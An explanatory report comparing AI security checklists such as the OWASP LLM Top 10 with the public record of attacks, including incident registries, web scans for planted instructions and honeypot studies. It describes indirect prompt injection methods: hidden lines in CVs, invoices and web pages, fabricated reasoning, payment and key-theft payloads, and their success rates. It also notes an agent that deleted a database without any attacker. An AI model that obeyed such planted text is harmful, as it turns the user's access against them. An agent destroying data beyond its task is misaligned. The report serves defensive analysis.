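# How well AI security checklists match attacks observed in the wild

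## What AI security checklists are, and what it means for one to match attacks

AI security checklists are published lists of risks, safeguards and practices for people who build or protect software that uses artificial intelligence. Most current ones concern large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Publishers of these checklists include the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit best known for its list of web vulnerabilities; the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); MITRE, a US nonprofit that does security research for government; and large software vendors. This report also uses "checklist" for catalogues too long to tick off line by line.

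The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of its newest list in 48 hours. That shows high demand, but not whether the advice fits the attacks people actually suffer. Judging the fit requires some understanding of how the software works.

### How an LLM application is put together

An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model and uses its output. One example is an assistant that answers questions about a company's accounts. Its developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which set out the model's task and limits. When a user types a question, the application searches a store of documents and adds the relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It may also add earlier turns of the conversation and descriptions of tools, which are functions the model can request the application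 to run, such as a database query or an outgoing email. The application joins all of this into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model extends the sequence one token at a time.

The application may display the new text on a screen. If the text is a request to run a tool, the application runs the tool, adds the result to the sequence and calls the model again. An application that repeats this loop, taking actions over several steps, is an agent. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools, each with a name and a plain-language description. The application gives the model these descriptions, forwards the model's requests to the server and returns the results. Developers then don't have to write a new integration for every service, but text written by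 the server's operator enters the model's input. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists malicious tool descriptions as a separate threat.

Markers in the sequence label each piece as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. Model developers train models to give some labels priority, but nothing in the model enforces the ranking. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) traces many of the vulnerabilities in LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It likens the problem to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

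Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but it may be harder to prevent. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs may never have an equivalent defence, because a model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token.

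*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides experimental support for this picture. The researchers built probes that measure how a model internally represents the source of text. Injected text occupied the same region as the trusted role whose style it copied, whatever its label. They then planted fabricated reasoning, written to resemble the model's own, in user prompts and tool outputs. The attack succeeded 60% of the time against leading models, compared with baseline rates near zero, and the measured degree of confusion predicted success before the model produced any tokens. The 60% figure applies to one attack on the models of early 2026. The finding about style and labels is more lasting, since Ye and colleagues saw the same mechanism in ordinary injections against agents.

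### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is input that makes a model act against the application developer's intentions. In direct prompt injection, the user types this input. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places it in content the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a document. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, where a candidate can hide an instruction to approve the application in their CV without needing an account on the system. The user is often the victim of an indirect attack, and the attacker benefits from whatever access the user has given the application.

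A jailbreak is input that gets a model past restrictions on what it may produce, for instance a refusal to help with weapons. Security writers disagree about whether this is a form of prompt injection. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", says the two are different. His definitions, reprinted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, say that prompt injection requires combining a developer's trusted text with someone's untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters. Willison criticises an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, over this distinction. The 2025 edition puts both under a broader heading, "direct prompting attacks". OWASP's 2026 definition of prompt injection is wider still, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite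 Limited Incidents*, and includes a legitimate user's input if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

This distinction affects every count of attacks. Coaxing forbidden instructions out of a model with no application around it is a direct prompting attack under NIST's scheme, but it isn't prompt injection under Willison's. Two analysts can therefore get quite different totals from the same incident reports.

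### What kinds of guidance exist

Risk lists, the best-known kind, set out what developers should worry about in rough order of importance. The current example is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (August 2026), which offers explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations to developers, architects and security managers. One entry is "excessive agency", which means that an application has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. A companion list for agents, published in December 2025, uses the same format. Its entries, introduced in Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, include goal hijacking, tool misuse, poisoned memory and "rogue agents". According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), OWASP applies the LLM list while the model is a component, and the agentic list once the model acts through tools and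 carries memory between sessions. Many incidents are borderline, and OWASP advises reading both lists.

In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) praise the OWASP approach for turning complicated ideas into clear advice. They add that it gives little insight into how attackers work, which was never its purpose.

The main catalogue of attack techniques is MITRE ATLAS, which sorts hostile behaviour into tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve) and techniques (how), and includes mitigations and case studies. MITRE recommends it for threat assessment and for red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) suggests it for threat modelling, in which a team works out in advance how someone might attack its design, and warns that teams without a shared vocabulary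 tend to overlook risks or reduce them to box-ticking.

ATLAS also changes quickly, so any comparison between it and real attacks should give the date of the version used. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques for the September 2025 version, while Leung and colleagues give 84 for November. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project phase that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

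Management frameworks address the organisation more than the code. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, groups its advice under four functions (govern, map, measure, manage), and the Generative AI Profile of July 2024 applies them to generative models. A risk manager can use these documents to decide who owns a risk and how the organisation will track it, but they rarely specify what code a programmer should write.

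Control catalogues are closer to what an auditor needs. A control is a specific measure meant to prevent, limit or detect harm, such as a permission limit or an approval step. The AI Controls Matrix, which the industry body Cloud Security Alliance published in July 2025, contains 243 control objectives in 18 domains. A cloud customer can ask a supplier to respond to each one.

Governments publish baselines, which are minimum expectations for everybody. The UK issued a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. The European standards body ETSI built on it with a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then a European standard, EN 304 223, at the end of 2025. Such baselines can reach practitioners through guidance like David C's post, which turns the ETSI specification into steps on awareness, design, hardening and monitoring for this one class of attack.

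Vendors write guides too. Google introduced its Secure AI Framework in June 2023, and Microsoft published a taxonomy of failures in agents in April 2025. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) presents a later and much larger framework, with 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. A table in the report scores Cisco's framework and its rivals on seven dimensions, and only Cisco's gets a "yes" on all seven. The table deserves some suspicion, because in December 2025 it gave ATLAS a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, three months after MITRE had added techniques for poisoning an agent's memory and for stealing data through an agent's tools.

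People also use these documents for purposes they weren't written for. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that security teams use the LLM list as a coverage checklist for threat modelling and red teaming. Leung and colleagues observe that insurers and underwriters refer to the OWASP and MITRE catalogues. Respan, which sells red-teaming software and so has an interest in the subject, notes that OWASP's documents have no legal force but that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline. A list written to raise awareness can thus become a condition of sale, though its wording may not be suited to that use.

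Publishers connect the documents with crosswalks, tables that assign the items of one list to the categories of another. OWASP's 2026 edition has mappings to NIST, ATLAS and its own agentic list. Crosswalks save compliance teams a lot of work, but they carry over duplication from the lists they connect. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that the NIST taxonomy has separate entries for indirect prompt injection and for "misaligned outputs" that describe identical attacks, and that model poisoning has three identifiers. As a result, one incident can easily count as two or three matches.

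### What counts as evidence of an attack

Reports of AI security failures differ a great deal in what they prove, and five kinds need separate treatment:

- An attack with realized harm is one in which a real party lost something, such as money, data or service.
- An observed attempt is an attack that somebody really launched, with no known consequence.
- A demonstrated exploit is an attack that researchers showed to work on a product, without a known victim.
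- A red-team result comes from authorised testing and often takes the form of a success rate. That rate depends on the testers' skill, effort and choice of targets.
- A no-adversary failure is harm that an AI system did when nobody was attacking it.

MITRE has its own scale for the same problem. Since September 2025, it has given each ATLAS technique a maturity level: "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. A "realized" technique need not have harmed anyone, so the level can include observed attempts as well as damaging breaches. "Demonstrated" combines red-team results with exploits against products. The scale excludes failures that involve no adversary, because ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do.

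The agentic list shows why the sorting matters. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present its examples as the experience of early adopters and "not theoretical risks". The examples include EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and an incident at the coding company Replit in which an agent deleted a database with no attacker involved. Both are real and belong in a discussion of risk, but neither is a case of a criminal using an agent to steal from someone.

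### Three meanings of "match"

A checklist can match attacks in three senses, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

To test whether a checklist names the risks that occur, one can take incidents and look for the entry each belongs under. Broad entries make this test easy to pass. If prompt injection means any input with unintended effects, many failures will fit it after the fact. The order of the entries also matters. Prompt injection ranks first on OWASP's 2026 list, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not make the top ten on incident counts alone.

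Checklist advice should be specific enough for a developer to follow and for somebody else to check. A fair standard is that two reviewers who examine the same application should agree on whether it follows the advice. OWASP's advice to cap the number of requests from a single source meets this standard, because a reviewer can send too many requests and see whether the application blocks them. Its advice to design applications as if the model's instruction boundary will fail is probably wiser, but it leaves the developer to work out which actions to restrict and how far.

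The hardest question to answer is whether following the advice reduces harm, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A company that adopts a control and suffers no attack may just have been lucky. A control that is easy to check isn't necessarily effective either. For example, a filter that blocks known malicious phrases is simple to specify and inspect, but David C warns against relying on one because an attacker can reword the same request endlessly.

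An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A letting agency builds an assistant that reads contractors' emailed invoices and prepares payments. The agency works from a checklist whose entry on prompt injection advises keeping untrusted content separate from instructions and having a person approve every payment. A fraudster sends an invoice in a regular plumber's name, with a hidden line that makes the assistant substitute a new bank account. The bookkeeper sees "Plumber, £840", recognises the name and approves the payment.

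The checklist named the risk, but its advice on separation was hard to check. The developer had put markers around each invoice, and nobody could say whether that was enough. An auditor could easily have checked the advice on approval and would have passed it, because the button existed and the log recorded the click. But the approval screen did not show the account number, so the £840 still went to the fraudster. A rule in the payment software that refused any account not already on file would have stopped the transfer, whatever the model had produced. That rule would not have helped if the assistant had misread a genuine invoice and paid the plumber £8,400 instead of £840.

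## What the public record of attacks on AI applications contains and omits

The letting agency in that example could write off its £840, change its payment software and tell nobody. Anyone who later compared checklists with attacks would miss this case and have no way of knowing. All such comparisons rely on events that somebody chose or was obliged to publish, and publishers differ a lot in what they look for.

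### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 records of failures and flaws in AI agents that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, researchers' disclosures, threat intelligence, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidate records, many of which described the same events. To find duplicates, they proposed links between candidates that shared an identifier, a source, a quotation, or both vendor and date, or that had similar titles. One curator reviewed every proposed link, and merging the duplicates removed 115 candidates.

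Kumar and colleagues admitted an event to the registry only if they had at least one source they could retrieve and a verbatim quotation establishing the event or the flaw. They excluded another 52 leads that failed this rule from every count. For 30 of the admitted records, they had only a secondary report. The rule ensures that somebody made each claim but not that the claim is right, and they did not try to reproduce the attacks.

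The totals also depend on scope and on the unit of counting. They exclude deepfakes, disputes over training data and jailbreaks that only produce text, unless a concrete safety control failed. A malware campaign with thousands of downloads counts as one record, as does a single deleted database. Comparing the 487 records with the 7,714 incidents in OWASP's corpus therefore requires first checking what was counted in each.

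The labels also rely on the judgment of one curator, who assigned or settled them all. A second person checked every record but could see the existing labels, so the registry has no measure of how often two independent reviewers would agree. The team's employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that the paper declares.

The registry records how an event became public separately from whether anyone suffered harm, which is its most useful feature. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, counts as a demonstrated exploit because nobody documented harm to a customer, although a paper about it has "real-world" in its title. The table below gives counts for the full catalogue and for the main group, the 336 records where the system used generative AI and the agent itself took the action.

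| How the event became public | All records | With realized harm | Main group | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) | 56 | 44 (79%) |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 (95%) | 38 | 34 (89%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 (1%) | 164 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) | 78 | 1 (1%) |
| Total | 487 | 184 (38%) | 336 | 81 (24%) |

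The five cases of harm in the disclosure and research rows are unusual. In one demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented to the test.

### Why 38% is not the risk of using an agent

The 38% in the bottom row is an average over four very different kinds of record, weighted by how many of each the team happened to find. It therefore doesn't measure how often agent incidents cause harm, or how dangerous agents are. Of the 202 records of field attacks and failures without an adversary, 179 involved harm, compared with five of the 285 records of disclosures and demonstrations.

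If a vendor published 199 more flaws that it had already fixed, two of them with known victims, the overall share of entries with known victims would drop from 38% to 27%, though no agent would be any safer. The share would have been 63% if the team had excluded responsible disclosures.

The 84% in the top row needs the same caution. A field attack usually becomes public because it hurt someone, while a failed one rarely gives anyone something to report, so the figure doesn't mean that five in six real attacks succeed. Researchers publish a flaw because they found it, ideally before anyone has used it. In both cases, the reason for publication largely determines whether the published case involves harm.

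A handful of publishers also strongly influence the share of records that involve realized harm. The largest source in the main group, the independent security research site Embrace The Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records. None of those 75 involved realized harm. When Kumar and colleagues removed them, the share rose from 24% to 31%, making agents look more dangerous by this measure. When they removed the ten largest sources, it rose to 67 of 166, or 40%. The 170 records removed in that step included only 14 cases of harm, which suggests that the biggest publishers mostly report flaws and seldom report losses.

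The gap between the 24% and the 40% shows how much the figure depends on who was writing, and the 40% is no better an estimate of risk. A conventional 95% interval around the 24% runs from 20% to 29%, but it treats the records as independent. When the team resampled whole source sites instead of single records, the interval widened to 15–38%. Even the wider interval covers only uncertainty within the collection.

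The labels are also uncertain. In 113 records across the full catalogue, it is debatable whether an agent "acted". Under the labels Kumar and colleagues chose, 33% of the records in which the agent acted involved harm, including records about systems without generative AI. They calculated that this share could range from 27% to 42% if every doubtful label went one way or the other.

The mix of records could mislead a developer who is deciding how much freedom to give an agent. Approval steps may well help, but the registry can't show that they do. In the main group, harm appears in 8% of records about assistants, 8% for agents that must ask for approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. However, 23 of the 25 records about approval-gated agents are disclosures or demonstrations, whereas 33 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents come from field attacks or no-adversary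 failures. Giving each level of autonomy the same mix of record types, using the full catalogue, changes the shares to 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, which no longer show a clear rise with autonomy. These adjusted figures are also shaky, since the one for approval-gated agents rests on three records from the field.

Of the 184 cases of realized harm, 87 involved no attacker. Physical systems without generative AI inflate that number, because 43 of the 44 records about them involve harm. The main group excludes those systems, and 34 of its 81 cases still involved no attacker. The exact proportion is unreliable, since victims of embarrassing accidents and victims of fraud may not be equally willing to talk about what happened. Even so, a checklist that covers only attacks would miss a large part of the documented harm.

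### Instructions planted on web pages

Researchers can look for indirect prompt injection on the public web without waiting for a victim to report an attack. In April 2026 Google published a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The team first searched for phrases common in such attacks, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. This search produced mostly false alarms, because papers and blog posts about prompt injection quote the same phrases. The team then used the Gemini model to judge whether each match belonged to the document around it, and reviewed the results manually.

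Most of the remaining cases looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. One site had a hidden line instructing AI assistants to change their tone. Some owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over competitors. Others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data, which were cruder than methods researchers had published in 2025. It found some commands to delete files as well, but considered them unlikely to work.

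Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The post gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The increase is evidence of growing interest, but a weak basis for a forecast.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) counted prompt injections on the web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts, for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers sorted the matches by context, partly in groups of near-identical cases, and accepted 12,075 as real instructions to a machine. These instructions appeared on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million URLs and one host in 87,000. Searches of Censys and Shodan, which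 index machines connected to the internet, added 3,312 instructions, for a total of 15,387.

The purposes of these instructions, which can overlap, are a long way from the usual picture of an attack:

- 8,894 tried to disrupt the reader's output, nearly all by asking for rubbish such as random numbers.
- 4,093 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work.
- 3,096 tried to expose AI systems, for example by making a job application written by AI reveal itself.
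- 1,521 tried to promote a product, page or person.
- 13 tried to extract data, such as a system prompt or a secret key.

Another 2,632 gave no clear purpose. Within the disruptive group, 157 contained commands, some of them destructive.

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had written 81% of the instructions. An employer who hides a line to catch automated applications makes a model act against its developer's intentions. Most definitions count this as prompt injection, but few people would call the employer an attacker. A count of "prompt injections in the wild" therefore mixes fraudsters with people guarding their own websites, who are far more numerous in this collection.

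The number of pages is weak evidence of how many people were involved. One template, a request for a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found no proof of coordination, and copying would explain the repetition as well as coordination would.

The study describes the instructions as durable because 66% of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained one. This check covered only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so it missed pages whose owners had removed theirs by then. Another check in the study suggests more turnover. Of the 4,608 instructions in ordinary page elements, 1,583 had disappeared by January 2026, although some of those sites may have shown different content to an automated browser.

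All these counts are lower bounds. The searches looked only for known phrases in text, so they could miss unfamiliar wording, other languages and instructions inside images. An ordinary crawler would also miss instructions that a site shows only to AI agents.

Security companies have published smaller but more alarming collections. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. The intent was clearly criminal, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use. Its other cases include a fake betting site designed to get AI systems to recommend it and a page that tried to sign visitors up for a paid plan.

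Unit 42 grades severity by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information about which attempts worked. It therefore rates a hidden line telling an AI agent to delete its database as "critical", even if no agent with access to a database ever reads it. Google compared similar commands to pranks. The two companies don't really disagree about the facts, because Unit 42 is grading what would happen if the command worked, while Google is guessing whether it will.

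*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post by Sewani from April 2026, lists ten instructions that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. They range from a request for a poem about corn to step-by-step directions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Another is a request for an API key, the credential that a program uses to access a service. The same page includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking competition, so it may be a puzzle rather than an attempted theft. Sewani writes that a real-world action follows in every case, but identifies no agent that acted and no victim.

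Sewani takes the repeated templates as a sign of organised tooling. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered both April reports, noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. It is safer to assume the templates were not coordinated, because Khodayari and colleagues found a lot of copying among people who appear to share only a dislike of scrapers.

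### From a planted instruction to a victim

A planted instruction harms someone only if an application reads the page, the model follows the instruction, the application has enough access to carry it out, and no other safeguard stops it. A web crawl does not show whether any of these conditions are met.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow planted instructions by taking 100 of those they had found and asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, each in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did so more often, reaching 8% when they received a page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. The models had no tools, so a successful attack only spoiled a summary. The low rates for some formats are partly misleading, since a quarter of the runs on the rawest format ended in an error,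 usually because the page was too long for the model.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the AI search company Perplexity and two US universities, gets closer to real use because it starts from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 of these pages, and the team added others that matched suspicious phrases. Removing duplicates left 1.09 million pages. Three models then each checked every page twice for an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task, and the team kept the 58,036 pages where at least four of the six checks found one.

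Those pages make up 5.3% of the candidates, but the candidates were already suspicious. The paper doesn't report how many pages the agent read in total, so no one can work out how often a user's agent meets such an instruction. The study does establish that agents in ordinary use encounter many planted instructions, which neither Common Crawl study could show.

Chen and colleagues also tested a sample of the instructions, unchanged, on seven agents in a sealed environment. Most of the sample came from pages that the deployed agent had read, and the rest came from an earlier test set. The instructions worked on between 5 and 41 of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent (0.49% to 4.00%). These rates apply to fixed text and don't measure how often an attacker who rewrites the text after each failure would succeed.

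The two tests used different models, tasks and definitions of success, yet both found success rates in the low single-digit percentages for typical web injections. This makes it plausible that planted instructions are common while documented victims are rare. Victims may still be more common than the record suggests, because even a 1% success rate could lead to many successful attacks on an assistant that reads millions of pages, and many users would never find out why a summary recommended one shop over another.

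### What other databases can add

Other collections fill some of these gaps but have different biases. The AI Incident Database groups public reports, many of them news stories, into incidents and covers all kinds of AI harm, so it is a good place to find events outside the security field. According to Kumar and colleagues, details such as how much autonomy a system had are optional, which makes it hard to match an event to a checklist entry. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, clusters news stories automatically and includes hazards as well as incidents. AIAAIC, another public collection, also includes controversies. Totals from any of the three will therefore include events in which no one lost anything.

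The case studies in MITRE ATLAS illustrate techniques, so they help readers understand how an attack works step by step. However, they are not a representative sample of attacks, and they leave out failures that involved no adversary.

Vulnerability databases record flaws in products. The main public system gives each flaw a CVE identifier, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds details. An entry shows that a particular product had a weakness, which helps in checking whether a checklist covers known flaws. It usually contains little information about how many customers the flaw affected or what they lost. Kumar and colleagues point out that even in this mature field, audits have found inconsistencies large enough to change researchers' conclusions.

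Vulnerability records and disclosures are the better starting point for checking whether a checklist covers known weaknesses, while incident databases are better for questions about harm. Combining the two kinds of source reintroduces the problem with the 38% figure.

### What leaves no record

For anyone trying to judge security advice, the most damaging omission is blocked attempts. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that hold. If a thousand companies stopped frauds by refusing payments to unknown bank accounts, and the same control failed at one other company, an incident registry would contain only the failure. An incident record can show that a safeguard is insufficient, but it provides almost no evidence about safeguards that work, and most of the registry's sources don't mention controls at all.

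Private settlements are missing from the registry because a business that compensates a customer quietly has no motive to publish, and the registry requires a source that someone can retrieve. Even for public incidents, too few of the registry's sources reported financial damage for the team to analyse it, so the public record can't be used to rank AI failures by cost.

Flaws in hosted services can also go unrecorded. When a vulnerability affects software that customers install, the vendor has to tell them to update, and a public identifier helps everyone track the repair. Customers don't have to do anything when the flaw is in a chatbot or agent that runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can pay the researcher who reported it, fix it and publish nothing. Kumar and colleagues sensibly treat identifiers as optional and don't take a missing one as a sign that no flaw existed, but that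 solves the problem only for flaws that someone described elsewhere.

The registry's team searched in English and learned of some foreign events only through English summaries in the AI Incident Database. The team didn't record each event's language or country, so the size of the resulting gap is unknown. The web scans also relied on English phrases. Data from Chen and colleagues suggest that language matters, since in 24.4% of their attacked pages the instruction and the page had no language in common, most often because the instruction was in English and the page wasn't. English-language searches would catch many of those instructions but would be less likely to catch a Korean instruction on a Korean page.

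Disclosure habits distort comparisons between companies too. A vendor that rewards researchers and publishes every fix will have more records than a rival that does neither, so ranking products by their number of records would make the more open company look worse.

The public record can't show how often AI applications cause harm. Calculating a rate requires dividing the number of harmful events by the number of systems, users or tasks exposed to them, and the record has only an incomplete count of the events and no count of the exposure. Twenty incidents would be alarming for a product with a hundred users but unremarkable for one with a hundred million. NASA's collection of voluntary aviation safety reports has the same limitation, and NASA warns against estimating frequencies from it. However, aviation has separate records of the number of flights, while nobody publishes equivalent figures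 for AI agents.

Even estimates of how many AI servers are open to the internet vary widely. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines, doesn't ask for a password by default. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites one search that found nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers and another study that counted 152,137 over 362 days. The first figure is a snapshot, while the second adds up all the servers that appeared during the year, including those online only briefly. For the same number of attacks, the attack rate per server would be more than seven times as high using the first figure as using the second.

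Elzer and colleagues avoided this problem by running four honeypots, decoy servers with no legitimate users, for 84 days from June to September 2026. The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, or about 870 per decoy per day. Most came from automated programs looking for servers and listing the models on them. A smaller number were attempts to exploit the server, for instance to mine cryptocurrency, and some were attempts at prompt injection.

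The daily average is less informative because a single address sent 63,690 of the requests, more than a fifth of the total, while the typical address sent two or three. Since the decoys had no model behind them, the study can't show which attacks would have succeeded. It also covers bare model servers, while most checklist advice is for the applications that developers build on top of a model. No published study of those applications yet reports both how many systems were exposed and how many attacks succeeded.

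## Whether the lists name the risks that occur

Even an incomplete public record can show whether a list has missed a recurring kind of harm. The edition of the LLM Top 10 that OWASP published in August 2026 was the first it had compared with a large collection of incidents. The incidents supported much of the list, but practitioners' views on two entries, prompt injection and misinformation, differed sharply from the incident record.

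### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Hundreds of practitioners give their views on which risks matter most, and earlier editions relied on that judgment. For the 2026 edition, the project also gathered 7,714 incident records. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a company that sells software security tools, that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. The project then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category, and 6,639 of the records had enough detail to be sorted.

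The final ranking gives the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders see the list as a consensus product and feared that one noisy year of data would override practitioners' judgment. They wanted the data to be able to move an entry by a tier if it differed widely from the vote, but not to rewrite the list.

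| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that makes the model act against the developer's intentions |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Private data reaching someone who should not have it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | More tools, permissions or autonomy than the job requires |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised models, packages or data from outside suppliers |
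| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with training data or with the model itself |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests that run up costs or exhaust the service |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong output that people or programs act on |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of the system prompt, tool descriptions and other text that users don't see |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the document search behind retrieval-augmented generation |
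| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Passing the model's output to other software without checking it |

The eighth entry was called "system prompt leakage" in 2025 and had a narrower scope. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from another security company, describes excessive agency as the biggest climber, but it rose three places while unbounded consumption rose four. Some developers may not have noticed these changes at first, because OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the newest when Eric checked it on 12 August (*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, 2026).

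The vote and the incidents both support sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency as risks. Invicti says sensitive information disclosure is the only entry where the two match fully. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's press release, says the agreement is clearest on excessive agency. Zenity sells security for agents, so it has a stake in that entry, but Invicti also reports strong agreement there.

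Most records from vulnerability databases describe flaws and seldom victims, so they are weaker evidence than the word "incident" suggests. The security engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that the data shows what has caused real-world harm, but most of these records can't show that. OWASP's comparison mainly tests whether practitioners worry about the kinds of problem that the databases record.

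The 1,075 unsorted records could also matter, because they outnumber the roughly 660 that each category would hold if the sorted records were spread evenly over ten categories. Badly described records may be more common for some risks than for others. Neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs reports how often the classifiers agreed with a human reader.

### How prompt injection kept first place

Since prompt injection would miss the top ten on incident counts alone, OWASP must have sorted the incidents into at least eleven categories, with prompt injection eleventh or lower. Suppose it came twelfth. The simplest way to combine the two sources is a weighted average of ranks, where a lower score is better:

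- Prompt injection, first in the vote and twelfth on incidents, scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75.
- Sensitive information disclosure, if it came second on both, scores 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.0.
- Excessive agency, if it came third on both, scores 3.0.

Prompt injection would finish third under this rule. Moving it up to eleventh on incidents would lower its score only to 3.5 and leave it third. OWASP would have had to give the incident data less than about 9% of the weight, instead of 25%, to keep prompt injection first.

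OWASP may have averaged scores instead of ranks. Unlike ranks, scores can show how strongly voters preferred one entry to another. For example, on a scale from 0 to 100, prompt injection might get 95 from voters and 5 from the incidents, while sensitive information disclosure gets 70 from each. The weighted scores would then be 72.5 and 70, and prompt injection would rank first. It keeps first place if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incidents. In this example, its lead is 25 points, and a third of its 65-point deficit is about 22.

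The project's leaders may also have used their judgment in the ranking. ReversingLabs reports that the three-to-one balance determines every rank. Invicti, however, gives OWASP's explanation for the low count as the main reason prompt injection stayed on top, which would mean the explanation influenced the ranking. Neither account includes the formula, vote totals or incident counts needed to tell which is right.

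Prompt injection had one of the two widest gaps between the vote and the incident data, yet it finished first, where the voters had put it. That ranking is best read as the well-informed opinion of practitioners, which the incident data did not confirm. The voters were also not judging the risk afresh, because OWASP's two previous editions had listed prompt injection as the leading risk.

### Do good defences explain the low count?

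OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes it as writing, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." The explanation is reasonable, since blocked attacks rarely enter the public record.

But the same argument applies to every well-known risk. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of private data, which came second in the ranking, yet the incident record contains many such leaks. Defenses can explain the difference only if those against injection work much better than those against leaks, or if their successes are less visible. Neither Invicti nor Infosecurity Magazine reports evidence from OWASP for either claim.

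People involved with the list also think the defences are weak. OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" two months before the new edition appeared (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is now unavoidable and that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them.

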